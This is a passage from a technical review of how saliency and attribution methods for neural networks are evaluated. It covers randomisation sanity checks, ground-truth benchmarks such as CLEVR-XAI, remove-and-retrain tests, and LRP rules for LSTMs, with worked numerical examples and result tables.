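Yona and Greenfeld's result doesn't rule out the finding about later layers, though. They compared networks that differed in every layer, so the early layers may account for all of the difference between the maps. In the espresso task, a network can learn to suppress baboons in its convolutional layers, since baboons never affect the label, and guided backpropagation responds to that kind of filtering. A harder test would use a picture of two objects, each matching a possible answer, and compute a map for each answer. The random-class comparison is closer to this test, and guided backpropagation failed it.

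### Noise lowers the score, and large activations survive

A method could pass the randomisation test by ignoring the network completely. If it gave every pixel a new random number each time, its maps before and after randomisation would be unrelated, and it would get the best possible result. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed this for SSIM. One of its two factors is

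(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps in a small window, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. The covariance of unrelated noise is zero on average, which leaves a value near zero. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so part of the plain gradient's good score may come from the noise and not from any sensitivity to the weights.

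Their second objection is that randomising the top layers leaves much of the network's behaviour in place. The lower layers still respond strongly to some regions and hardly at all to others, and random weights above them are unlikely to reverse this. Binder and colleagues put a number on it for a single unit with random normal weights. Let its inputs include n_L large activations and n_S small ones, each large one at least K times any small one. If the large activations together raise the unit's value, the probability that the small ones raise it at least as much is at most

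1/2 − (1/π) · arctan(K / √(n_S / n_L))

With equal numbers and K = 5, this is about 6%. A correct map would therefore often mark the same regions before and after randomisation, so a method could score worse because its maps are correct.

Skip connections also preserve part of the signal when a layer's weights are randomised, because they carry the layer's input past those weights. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single convolutional layer in ResNet-34, the 1,000 logits still correlated strongly with their old values. An LRP map of the correct class also barely changed, as it should when the outputs stay similar.

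*Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) applied the test top-down, bottom-up and one layer at a time to a method that explains distances between pairs of inputs. Eleven of the twelve correlations were between −0.18 and 0.30, but the other was 0.92, when only the fourth listed layer was random. That correlation alone can't show whether the method is insensitive to that layer or the layer mattered little for this pair.

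Binder and colleagues also found that guided backpropagation did better than the plain gradient on a different kind of test, which replaces the highest-scoring regions of a photograph with blurred copies and measures how fast the class probability falls. The two kinds of test rank the methods in opposite orders.

These objections explain why some similarity is reasonable, but they apply less well to the random-class comparison, where every weight keeps its trained value. Two classes may both depend on the most active regions, but the network weights the features there differently for each class, often with opposite signs. Maps with an SSIM near 1 leave out those differences. The other methods' scores of 0.4 to 0.8 don't prove that their maps show the differences correctly, because noise could have lowered the scores.

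### What a pass or a failure establishes

A failure is informative when the network's output and the evidence behind it have both changed, because a map that stays the same can't explain the change. Guided backpropagation fails in this way when the last layers' weights change, so its maps are poor evidence about how a network chooses between classes. They may still serve other purposes. Sixt and colleagues give the example of brain scans for Alzheimer's disease, where local, low-level features can predict the diagnosis and little in the image is evidence against it.

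Passing the test shows only that the map depends on the weights in some way. The review *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) calls this a necessary but not sufficient condition for a correct explanation. For example, reversing the sign of every score in a gradient map produces a map that shows the opposite of each pixel's true effect. The reversed map still changes exactly as much as the original when the weights change, so it gets the same test result.

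Binder and colleagues conclude that researchers should treat the test as pass or fail and should not use the similarity scores to rank methods that pass.

### Revised tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test instead. Their first version reduces noise by averaging the maps of 50 slightly altered copies of each image before comparing them. It also randomises the network from the bottom up, so that strong activations in the early layers aren't preserved.

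This averaging made the gradient's maps before and after randomisation much more similar but barely affected the guided maps, which supports the objection about noise. However, the largest SSIM gap between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18.

The second version drops the comparison between maps. It sorts the scores of a map into bins and computes their entropy, ξ, which is low if most pixels fall into a few bins and high if they spread over many. The result is

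(ξ_random − ξ_trained) / ξ_trained

and a positive value means that the map became more complex when all the weights were randomised. Under this measure, guided backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient, the reverse of the original order.

That ranking is weaker support for guided backpropagation than it seems. Guided maps reproduce more of the photograph when the network is random, which is likely to raise their entropy, so a method that copies its input could score well. The measure also misses changes that leave the entropy the same. For example, a map that moved from one object to another of similar size and brightness would score about zero.

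Hedström and colleagues found no method that was best across all datasets and networks, and even random scores did not always come last. They also scored, from 0 to 1, how consistently each version of the test behaves under small and large disturbances. All versions, including the original, scored between about 0.52 and 0.74. When they used the test as a yes-or-no check, every attribution method they tried passed, including guided backpropagation. This agrees with the corrected finding, because randomising the whole network also randomises the early layers, which the guided map depends on.

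### Object detectors

An object detector draws boxes around objects and classifies each one, so a map can explain either the class or one coordinate of the box. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, randomised the weights of three detectors and compared maps for 15 images. They scored six properties by eye, such as whether the random network's map looked like the output of an edge detector. The best possible total was 7.

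| Detector | Guided backpropagation | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD512 | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

Padmanabhan and colleagues concluded that the result depends more on the detector than on the attribution method. The comparison is partly misleading for guided backpropagation because EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs, so the method behaves like the plain gradient, as they note. Its score of 7 is therefore not evidence that guided backpropagation works on a modern detector. Integrated gradients doesn't have this problem, and its scores differ less.

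They also ran the label test on a version of SSD trained to find debris in sonar images. They trained a second copy on random labels and distorted boxes, and every method produced different maps for the two copies.

They are inconsistent about Faster R-CNN. They state in their results that all methods pass the weight test on all detectors, but conclude that only EfficientDet-D0 passes. This is partly because a checkerboard pattern appears in the Faster R-CNN maps once the weights are random. The pattern shifts across the image as more weights become random, but its regular squares keep the SSIM high, so the high similarity score partly reflects the grid.

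## Tests with a known answer and tests that remove pixels

A map that passes the randomisation tests may still mark the wrong pixels. Checking this directly requires knowing which pixels the network used, but Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that anyone who knew this would not need an attribution method.

An outline of the object in a photograph is not a reliable standard for judging an attribution map, because the network may use other parts of the image. If it recognises a husky by the snow behind it, a correct map marks the snow. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) calls the ground truth for real photographs ill-defined for this reason. Researchers have instead used artificial data with a known signal, synthetic scenes in which only certain objects matter, and tests that remove the highest-scoring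 pixels to see how the network's output changes.

### A linear model with a distractor

Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, started with a single linear unit that has two inputs. Each data point is

x = y · (1, 0) + ε · (1, 1)

where y is the number that the unit should recover and ε is random noise. The first term is the signal, which appears only in the first input. The second is the distractor, which adds the same noise to both inputs. For example, y = 0.5 and ε = 2 give x = (2.5, 2).

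The unit can recover y by subtracting the second input from the first. Its weights are then (1, −1), and its output is 2.5 − 2 = 0.5. The gradient of a linear unit is its weight vector, (1, −1). The unit has no ReLU, so deconvolution and guided backpropagation also give (1, −1), up to scale. All three methods give the two inputs scores of equal size and opposite sign, although the signal direction is (1, 0) and the second input contains only noise.

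The weights depend heavily on the distractor. If the noise entered the two inputs with opposite signs, in the direction (1, −1), the unit would need weights of (1, 1). The second input's score would change from −1 to 1 even though the signal was the same. Gradient times input doesn't help either, because its scores of (2.5, −2) add up to the output of 0.5 but still contain the noise.

The signal direction has to come from data. Kindermans and colleagues estimate it by dividing the covariance between each input and the output by the variance of the output. In the example, this gives (1, 0) if the noise is independent of y. Their method, PatternNet, runs the ordinary backward pass with the learned directions in place of the weights. For units followed by a ReLU, it learns one direction for when the unit is on and another for when it is off.

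Whether (1, −1) is a mistake depends on the question. It correctly describes how the unit computes its output, since the unit needs the second input to cancel the noise, but it misrepresents the pattern the unit detects, which is what Zeiler and Fergus wanted deconvolution to show. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) criticises methods that give any importance to such inputs, which statisticians call suppressor variables. But a map that gave the second input zero would hide something the network uses. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of background pixels that a network uses to estimate how bright the lighting is. Marking them would mislead someone looking for the object but help someone who wants to know why the network fails in poor light.

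To see whether distractors matter in a deep network, Kindermans and colleagues tested the units of VGG-16 one at a time. They subtracted the estimated signal from a unit's input and measured how well a linear formula could predict the unit's output from the remainder. If the estimate is good, this prediction should be poor. Estimates based on the weights removed some of the information in the first layer, but overall they did little better than random directions, while the learned directions did much better.

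This is good evidence that a unit's weights don't show what the unit detects. It is weaker evidence against a finished guided map, which adds up many filters with positive coefficients and so leans towards the layer's input. Solving the linear example doesn't guarantee success in a deep network. When Kindermans and colleagues replaced 9 × 9 patches of photographs with their average colour, starting with the highest-scoring patches, the simple covariance estimate did worse than the weights. The version with separate directions for when a unit is on and when it is off did best.

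Clark and colleagues studied distractors in 8 × 8 pixel images that contain a T or an L made of four blocks. Smoothing the background noise makes neighbouring pixels correlated, so a network can use pixels outside the shape to cancel noise inside it. Smoothing lowered the share of top-scoring pixels that belonged to the shape, averaged over 16 attribution methods. Removing the correlations before training reversed much of this drop, but the benefit varied between methods.

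### CLEVR-XAI

In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek used computer-generated scenes of coloured spheres, cubes and cylinders on a plain grey surface. Each of the 10,000 images contains three to ten objects and comes with several questions. A simple question such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" concerns one object, whose pixels are known because a program drew the scene. Those pixels form the mask, where the scores should be.

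The questions in CLEVR-XAI matter because they change which object a map should highlight. On most ImageNet photographs, a map that always highlighted the centre would do well.

The tested network was a Relation Network, in which four convolutional layers process the image and an LSTM processes the question. The network combines every pair of positions in the last feature maps with the LSTM's summary of the question, passes each combination through four fully connected layers, and adds up the results. Three more fully connected layers then output one of 28 answers. The network answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly, and the comparison used only the questions it answered correctly.

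Arras and colleagues measured accuracy in two ways, after combining the scores for a pixel's three colour channels into one non-negative number:

- Mass accuracy is the share of the map's total score that lies inside the mask.
- Rank accuracy takes as many top-scoring pixels as the mask contains and gives the share of them that lie inside it.

Suppose two pixels inside the mask score 6 and 1, and two pixels outside it score 2 and 1. Mass accuracy is 7/10 = 0.7. The two highest scores are 6 and 2, and only the 6 is inside the mask, so rank accuracy is 0.5.

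The table gives the averages for the simple questions. The last column covers only questions about objects of at least 1,000 pixels.

| Method | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy | Mass accuracy, large objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Plain gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.82 |
| Deconvolution | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
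| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.29 |

Guided backpropagation did well for a method that needs only one backward pass. But its lead over the plain gradient depended on object size, and for large objects the gradient had higher mass accuracy. When Arras and colleagues enlarged the mask to include every object in the scene, guided backpropagation had a mass accuracy of 0.72, against 0.96 for LRP and 0.97 for integrated gradients. More than a quarter of its attribution therefore fell on the background. Some of that may be legitimate, because the masks leave out shadows, which the network could use to judge an object's shape.

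Using the masks assumes that the network uses the object in question. Arras and colleagues checked this with questions about colour, which the network can answer only from that object. The results were similar to the earlier ones, with 0.87 for LRP and 0.64 for guided backpropagation.

They also tried two variants each of deconvolution and guided backpropagation. One applied the modified rule at every ReLU, and the other applied it only at the ReLUs in the convolutional layers and used the ordinary gradient rule elsewhere. Guided backpropagation's accuracy was about 0.10 higher with the modified rule at every ReLU. Deconvolution's accuracy was near zero with the modified rule at every ReLU and about 0.15 higher with it only in the convolutional layers.

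The ReLU rules explain the near-zero result. This network has no max-pooling, so it has no switches. With the modified rule everywhere, nothing in deconvolution's backward pass depends on the image or the question, and the map for the answer "metal" would be the same for every scene, apart from its brightness. With the ordinary rule in the fully connected layers, the signal passes only through units that were on in the forward pass. The question helps determine which units were on, so it can help the map highlight the right object. Guided backpropagation keeps the information about which units were on in both variants.

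The table gives scores for the best variant of each method, chosen on the same questions used for scoring. This matters most for integrated gradients, whose mass accuracy was 0.27 when the reference was a black image instead of the average colour. Black pixels get no credit with a black reference, because they don't change along the path. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (Kavak and Wachinger, 2026) also found that the reference matters a great deal. Averaging over references of random noise ranked first among 15 methods on seven of the paper's nine measures.

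### Removing pixels without retraining

Removal tests work on ordinary photographs. A program sorts the pixels by attribution score, replaces the highest-scoring ones with a neutral value such as grey, and runs the network again. If the attribution map is right, the class score should fall quickly. Occlusion also measures such changes in the output, but uses them to make a map rather than to judge one made by another method.

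But a photograph with thousands of grey pixels is unlike anything in the training data. Hooker and colleagues measured the effect by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs. The accuracy of a trained ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a new network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The altered images still contained most of the information needed for classification, and the first network failed mainly because it had not been trained on such images.

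The ranking of attribution methods also depends on the replacement value. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, found this when they evaluated more than 15 methods on a ResNet-50, and they proved that it can happen even in a linear model. In the earlier example, f = 3x₁ + x₂ with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 5, setting x₂ to zero lowers the score by 5 and setting x₁ to zero lowers it by 3, so x₂ ranks first, as it does under gradient times input. If equal amounts of noise are added to the inputs instead, the noise in x₁ changes the score three times as much as the noise in x₂, so x₁ ranks first, as it does under the gradient.

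An insertion test instead starts from a blank image and adds the highest-scoring pixels first. Picard and colleagues found that its rankings were more stable, but about 80% of the insertion score came from images far outside the training distribution. According to *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025), a method can also game the test, reaching leading scores by optimising the insertion score directly, through computations that the unaltered image does not support.

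### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It has four steps:

1. Compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training images, five for each percentage.
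4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images.

A better map should make accuracy fall further, because the new networks have learned to treat the average colour as empty. Hooker and colleagues checked the idea on artificial data with 16 features, four of them informative. They ranked the informative features last, which is the worst possible ranking. Without retraining, accuracy soon fell, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it didn't fall until 75% of the features had been removed and only informative ones were left.

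They then compared attribution methods with a random choice of pixels and with a Sobel filter, a simple edge detector. The table shows the retrained networks' accuracy on ImageNet. Lower accuracy indicates a better method.

| Pixels chosen by | 10% removed | 50% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 72.65% | 69.13% | 63.53% |
| Sobel filter | 72.89% | 71.61% | 65.94% |
| Plain gradient | 72.94% | 70.97% | 66.75% |
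| Integrated gradients | 73.17% | 72.03% | 68.20% |
| Guided backpropagation | 72.29% | 71.18% | 70.38% |
| Guided backpropagation, squared and averaged | 69.74% | 52.21% | 15.53% |

With 90% of pixels removed, guided backpropagation did worst. Removing the pixels it scored highest did less damage than removing pixels at random. Hooker and colleagues write that the three basic methods were worse than random at every percentage, but in their detailed results, guided backpropagation slightly beat random choice at 10% on ImageNet, Birdsnap and Food 101.

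Part of the failure comes from the signs of the scores. Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels by signed score, which puts the most negative ones last. In guided maps, negative values often mark the dark side of an edge, so the 10% of pixels left after removal may still trace the object's outline. When the researchers squared the scores first, so that large negative values also counted as important, guided backpropagation improved by about 8 percentage points at 90% removal and slightly beat random choice.

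The last row of the table shows a much larger gain, obtained by making 15 noisy copies of a photograph, computing a guided map for each, and averaging the squared maps. Guided maps therefore contain information about where the important content is, even though a single map ranks pixels poorly.

However, some of the gain may come from smoother maps. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, improved ROAR scores with processing steps that use neither the network nor the data, so those steps cannot have added information about the network. They attributed the improvement to ROAR giving better scores to blurry masks. This makes sense because neighbouring pixels are similar. Removing every second pixel of a bird leaves the bird visible, whereas removing the same number in one block erases half of it.

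Results on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, fit this account. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that removing pixels according to their guided backpropagation scores did not reduce accuracy until 70% of the pixels were gone. Integrated gradients did equally badly, while Grad-CAM, which produces smooth maps, was among the best methods. Smoothing the maps from the paper's own method made it perform as well as Grad-CAM.

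Retraining also changes which network the test evaluates. Suppose two pixels always carry the same information and the original network reads only the first. A correct map marks the first pixel. When that pixel is removed, a new network learns to read the second, so the correct map gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant inputs can delay the drop in accuracy, and they test removing several percentages of pixels to catch it. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as better at indicating which features are key to the dataset than which are key to a particular network.

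### How one method can pass and fail

Grad-CAM ranked last on CLEVR-XAI but near the top on CIFAR-10, and the reverse was true of guided backpropagation. Maps do well on CLEVR-XAI when they put their scores on one, often small, object. A coarse map spreads its scores over the surroundings, while a map of sharp edges can stay on the object. In ROAR, removing the pixels that a coarse map highlights takes out whole regions, while removing those that a sharp map highlights leaves enough pixels between the edges for a new network to fill in the rest.

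Arras and colleagues treat the good result on CLEVR-XAI as evidence against the finding that guided maps barely change between classes, but the two tests vary different things. CLEVR-XAI changes the question, and with it the activity of the fully connected layers. The test with a random class keeps the photograph and all the activations the same and changes only the output to be explained. In CLEVR-XAI, the mask for the question about the cyan sphere is the same whether the map explains "metal" or "rubber", so a method could ignore the difference between the two answers and still get a perfect score.

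The results for LRP support this reading. The LRP variant that did best on CLEVR-XAI used the positive-only rule in all hidden layers, and that rule's maps converge whatever class they start from. The basic rule avoids this convergence but did very poorly when Arras and colleagues used it in every layer. A method can therefore be good at finding the relevant object but bad at showing why the network chose one answer over another.

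The tests also give conflicting results on whether the signs of attributions matter. Squaring the attributions, which removes their signs, improved results in ROAR. But *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024), which ranked 23 methods with a deletion test designed to keep altered images familiar to the network, found that signs matter more than researchers had assumed. One likely reason is that a retrained network can learn from evidence against a class as well as evidence for it, so removing either kind lowers its accuracy. When a test instead tracks one class's score in a single network, removing evidence against the class raises the score, and a map without signs can't be used to predict that increase.

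### Guided backpropagation in recent benchmarks

Newer benchmarks add little about guided backpropagation. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 methods on eight convolutional and transformer networks but includes neither guided backpropagation nor deconvolution. Sarpong and Commey's 2026 taxonomy covers both, but its main evidence against guided backpropagation is the randomisation result from 2018. CLEVR-XAI and ROAR remain the more detailed sources on how guided backpropagation compares with other methods, CLEVR-XAI in tests with a known answer and ROAR in tests that remove pixels.

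Both of those tests used convolutional networks. Nishankar and colleagues found that rankings from convolutional networks do not reliably carry over to transformers, even for methods that run on both.

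## Recurrent networks and state-space models

Written out one step at a time, a recurrent network is a deep feed-forward network. For a three-word sentence and an initial state of zero, the simple network hₜ = g(W hₜ₋₁ + U xₜ + b) computes

h₃ = g(W g(W g(U x₁ + b) + U x₂ + b) + U x₃ + b)

This is a network of three layers that share their weights, and each layer takes in one new word. The chain rule runs through it as usual. If f is the output, the derivative for the first word is

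∂f/∂x₁ = ∂f/∂h₃ · ∂h₃/∂h₂ · ∂h₂/∂h₁ · ∂h₁/∂x₁

The plain gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and occlusion all run on these networks unchanged. Each word enters as a vector of numbers, so the gradient methods usually combine the scores of its entries, for example by adding them, to get one score per word. Occlusion usually replaces the word's vector with zeros.

A standard recurrent network has no convolutional filters, and without max-pooling it has no switches for deconvolution to use. Deconvolution rectifies the signal because ReLU activations are never negative, but this reason doesn't apply to a state computed with the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which can be negative. Without these steps, deconvolution only multiplies by the transposes of W and U, which backpropagation already does. Guided backpropagation modifies the gradient only at ReLUs, and a standard LSTM has none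 because it uses tanh and the sigmoid σ. Captum would therefore return the plain gradient, as it does for any network without ReLU modules.

### Recurrent networks with ReLUs

If g is a ReLU, guided backpropagation does change the result, and it can remove an early word's negative score while keeping the last word's. Suppose h₁ = ReLU(x₁), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − h₁) and the output is h₂. With x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, the output is 2 and the gradient for x₁ is −1, which guided backpropagation replaces with zero at h₁. If instead the last input lowers the output, as in h₂ = ReLU(h₁ − x₂) with x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, then x₂ keeps its score of −1 because the backward signal passes through no ReLU after it becomes negative. Deconvolution gives the same scores in both cases.

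Guided backpropagation's tendency to copy the input carries over only partly to recurrent networks. Without biases, the guided signal at each step still can't have a negative dot product with the previous state and the current word taken together. But Nie and colleagues assume in their proof that the weights of different layers are independent, while an unrolled network uses the same W in every layer.

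These conclusions are derived from the formulas rather than measured. *When Explanations Lie* covers only feed-forward networks, and none of the recurrent comparisons described below includes guided backpropagation.

### Why a product counts twice

In place of the ReLU problem, LSTMs have a new one. Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, use the standard equations:

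- Input gate: iₜ = σ(Wᵢhₜ₋₁ + Uᵢxₜ + bᵢ)
- Forget gate: fₜ = σ(W_f hₜ₋₁ + U_f xₜ + b_f)
- Output gate: oₜ = σ(Wₒhₜ₋₁ + Uₒxₜ + bₒ)
- Candidate: gₜ = tanh(W_g hₜ₋₁ + U_g xₜ + b_g)
- Cell state: cₜ = fₜ · cₜ₋₁ + iₜ · gₜ
- Hidden state: hₜ = oₜ · tanh(cₜ)

The dots multiply vectors entry by entry. The cell state is the network's memory. The forget gate sets how much of it the network keeps at each step, and the input gate sets how much of the candidate is added to it. Each of the three products is a gate times a signal, and both factors depend on the input.

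Gradient times input counts such a product twice. If y = a · b with a = 2 and b = 3, the derivative with respect to a is 3, so the score of a is 3 × 2 = 6. The score of b is also 6, so the scores sum to 12, although y is only 6. Each factor gets credit for the whole product, because setting either one to zero would remove all of it.

Exact doubling is rare in an LSTM because the gate passes through a sigmoid. If the signal is linear in the input and there are no biases, gradient times input returns y · (1 + z(1 − σ(z))), where z is the weighted sum entering the gate and y is the gated signal. At z = 5, where the gate is almost fully open, the total is only 3% too high. At z = 1 it is 27% too high, and at z = −5 it has the wrong sign and about four times the size of y. Where the tanh levels off, gradient times input is too low instead. At an input of 2, the tanh outputs 0.96, but gradient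 times input returns only 0.14.

LRP and gradient times input agree in ReLU networks but differ in LSTMs. LRP passes relevance through the sigmoid or tanh unchanged, but it needs a rule for dividing relevance between the two factors of a product.

### Giving all the relevance to the signal

When a gate multiplies a signal, Arras and colleagues' 2017 rule assigns all of the product's relevance to the signal. They argue that the gate already had its effect in the forward pass, where it determined the product's size and therefore how much relevance the product receives.

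For example, suppose the old cell state is 1.2 with a forget gate of 0.5, and the candidate is 0.5 with an input gate of 0.8. The new cell state is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1. If its relevance is 10, the old state gets 6 and the candidate gets 4. With a forget gate of 0.25, the contributions would be 0.3 and 0.4, and the old state would get only about 4.3. The gate affects how the relevance is divided but receives none of it. In effect, the rule treats the gate as a fixed weight at each step, even though its value changes between steps.

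Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) compared this "signal-take-all" rule with three others in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*. The table shows how each of the four rules divides a product's relevance of 1 between its two factors, a gate of 0.8 and a signal of −0.6.

| Rule | Gate gets | Signal gets |
|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all | 0 | 1 |
| Proportional to the values | 4 | −3 |
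| Proportional to the absolute values | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Half each | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All four rules conserve relevance. The proportional rule uses a formula taken from sums, but the factors of a product don't add up to the product, so the rule can give them large scores of opposite sign for no good reason.

### Arithmetic with known answers

Arras and colleagues trained LSTMs with a single hidden unit to do arithmetic, to find out which rule is right. Each input is a sequence of random numbers in two columns. Two of the numbers, n_a and n_b, are in the first column and all the others are in the second. In one task the network outputs n_a + n_b, and in the other n_a − n_b. A correct attribution gives all the relevance to n_a and n_b, in proportion to their values. They trained 50 networks per task and used 2,500 test sequences of 13 or 14 steps, longer than any in training.

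| Method | Share on the two numbers, addition | Share on the two numbers, subtraction | Correlation with n_b, subtraction (ideal: −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, signal-take-all | 99.95% | 99.3% | −0.99 |
| Gradient times input | 99.7% | 98.3% | −0.99 |
| Occlusion | 99.8% | 25.4% | −0.69 |
| LRP, half each | 54.1% | 42.3% | −0.29 |
| LRP, absolute values | 18.0% | 15.1% | −0.23 |
| LRP, proportional | 18.1% | 15.0% | −0.08 |

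Spreading the relevance evenly would put about 15% on the two numbers, so the two proportional rules do hardly better than that.

Occlusion works for addition but not for subtraction. Subtraction requires the network to store which number came first, and every training sequence contained two numbers to subtract. Arras and colleagues suspect that removing one disrupts the network's computation. Contextual decomposition, a method for LSTMs that splits the hidden state into the part due to a chosen word and the rest, also works for addition but not for subtraction.

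The tasks suit signal-take-all because the gates mainly have to select numbers and the output is linear in the numbers selected. Gradient times input also passes the test, so the tasks are too simple to reveal the errors it makes with products and saturated units. Arras and colleagues describe the test as necessary but not sufficient.

### Sentiment, hybrid documents and verb agreement

The difference between LRP and squared gradients is clearer on real text. In 2017, Arras and colleagues applied both to a bidirectional LSTM, a pair of LSTMs that read a sentence in opposite directions. The model sorted sentences from film reviews into five classes, from very negative to very positive, with 46.3% accuracy. The words with the highest LRP scores for "very positive" included "funnier", "charm" and "gorgeous", while those with the highest squared gradients included "broken-down", "lackadaisical"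 and "mournfully". A squared gradient is never negative, so it can't separate evidence for a class from evidence against it.

They also deleted up to five words from each of 1,849 sentences. In correctly classified sentences, removing the words with the highest LRP scores reduced accuracy the most. In misclassified sentences, they removed the lowest-scoring words, which should be evidence against the correct class. LRP again had the largest effect, and the squared gradient did worse than random deletion because it gives its lowest scores to words that have little effect for or against the class.

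The 2019 comparison repeated this with up to three deleted words and scaled the results so that random deletion scores 0 and occlusion scores 100. For correctly classified sentences, signal-take-all scored 97, gradient times input 66 and the proportional rule 15, while the other two LRP rules were no better than random. Occlusion ranks words by nearly the same operation that the test performs, so 97 is close to the best score one could expect. For misclassified sentences the gap was smaller, as signal-take-all scored 49 and gradient times input 31.

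Signal-take-all assigns no score to gates, so it could miss the effect of a word like "not" if the word acts by closing a gate. Arras and colleagues averaged the scores for 213 phrases of the type "not good" that the network had classified as negative. The negation scored 2.5 on average and the positive word −1.4. The rule therefore captures at least part of the effect of "not" through the signals, though we can't tell from these averages how much of the effect it misses.

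*Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement* (Poerner, Roth and Schütze, 2018) presents two tests that need no human labels. For the hybrid documents, the researchers shuffled the sentences of a test set and joined them ten at a time. If a network assigns such a document to the topic "electronics", the highest-scoring word should be in a sentence from an electronics post. In the agreement test, a network reads a sentence up to the verb and predicts whether the verb is singular or plural, and the highest-scoring word should be the subject. The table gives the share of hits, counting only correct predictions in the agreement test.

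| Method | CNN, newsgroup posts | LSTM, newsgroup posts | LSTM, verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, gates held constant | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| DeepLIFT, gates held constant | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Gradient times input | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Occlusion of single words | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| LIMSSE | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Random word | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.27 |

LRP and gradient times input score the same on the convolutional network, as expected when ReLU is the only activation, but differ by 20 points on the LSTM. LIMSSE, Poerner and colleagues' own method, fits a linear model to the network's outputs on random snippets of up to six words. It scores best on topic classification, where a few words are enough, but it can't connect a verb to a subject outside the snippet.

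The agreement scores are less impressive than they look, because always choosing the word just before the verb gives 0.66. LIMSSE barely beats that baseline, and gradient times input beats it by only 7 points. Words other than the subject can also be legitimate clues. In "few if any events in history", the word "few" already signals a plural.

### Scores that fade for early steps

The backward signal for an early input crosses every later step. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, argue that it vanishes on the way. If the terms that pass through the recurrent weights die out, they write, what is left of each step is approximately

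∂hₜ/∂hₜ₋₁ ≈ oₜ · (1 − tanh²(cₜ)) · fₜ

A factor of 0.9 per step shrinks a signal to 0.5% of its size after 50 steps. The formula probably overstates the loss, because in the LSTM equations only the forget gate multiplies the cell state between steps. The output gate and the tanh apply when the network reads out the state. If the forget gate is near 1, the signal along this path hardly fades.

Fading is an error only when it affects inputs that the network uses. If the forget gate has erased an early input, a correct map should leave it blank.

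Ismail and colleagues tested this on sequences of random noise with 100 steps and 100 features. In a fixed box of steps and features, they added 1 to each value for one class and subtracted 1 for the other. When the box was in the first 30 steps, the LSTM's gradient map did not highlight it at all, but the LSTM was only 53.4% accurate, close to guessing, so it had made little use of the box. The box in steps 30 to 70 is a better test because the LSTM reached 98.6% accuracy and so must have used it. The measured overlap between map and input was still 0.000, and the example map marks only the last few steps.

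To fix this, they changed the network by adding "input-cell attention", which gives the LSTM a weighted mix of all inputs so far at each step. This creates a short path from the output back to every step. The overlap for the middle box rose to 0.124, which is still low on a scale from 0 to 1. However, the measure compares the map with the absolute values of the whole input, including noise, so even a perfect map of the box would score well below 1.

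Stronger evidence came from brain scans of people who performed a task and then rested. A network trained on the rest period alone did no better than chance at identifying the task. Yet more than 70% of the top-scoring tenth of features in the standard LSTM's map came from the rest period, and removing that tenth lowered accuracy by only 2%. When Ismail and colleagues instead removed the features ranked highest in the modified network's map, the standard LSTM's accuracy fell by 6%. The standard LSTM was therefore relying on earlier features that its own gradient map ranked too low.

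Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) later ran a larger benchmark, described in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*. They generated 70 artificial datasets and kept only models with more than 95% accuracy. They replaced the top-scoring values with fresh noise from the original distribution, which avoids the unfamiliar inputs that distort most removal tests. For the LSTM, none of the ten or so methods was clearly different from a random ranking. Across architectures, methods often found the right time steps but marked nearly every feature in them as important.

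Ismail and colleagues improved the saliency maps by scoring time steps and features separately. They masked a whole time step and measured how much the map changed, did the same for single features within the important steps, and multiplied the two scores. This works with any attribution method but requires computing many extra maps. *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (2021) instead changes how the model is trained and reports better maps on the same benchmark for the LSTM with input-cell attention.

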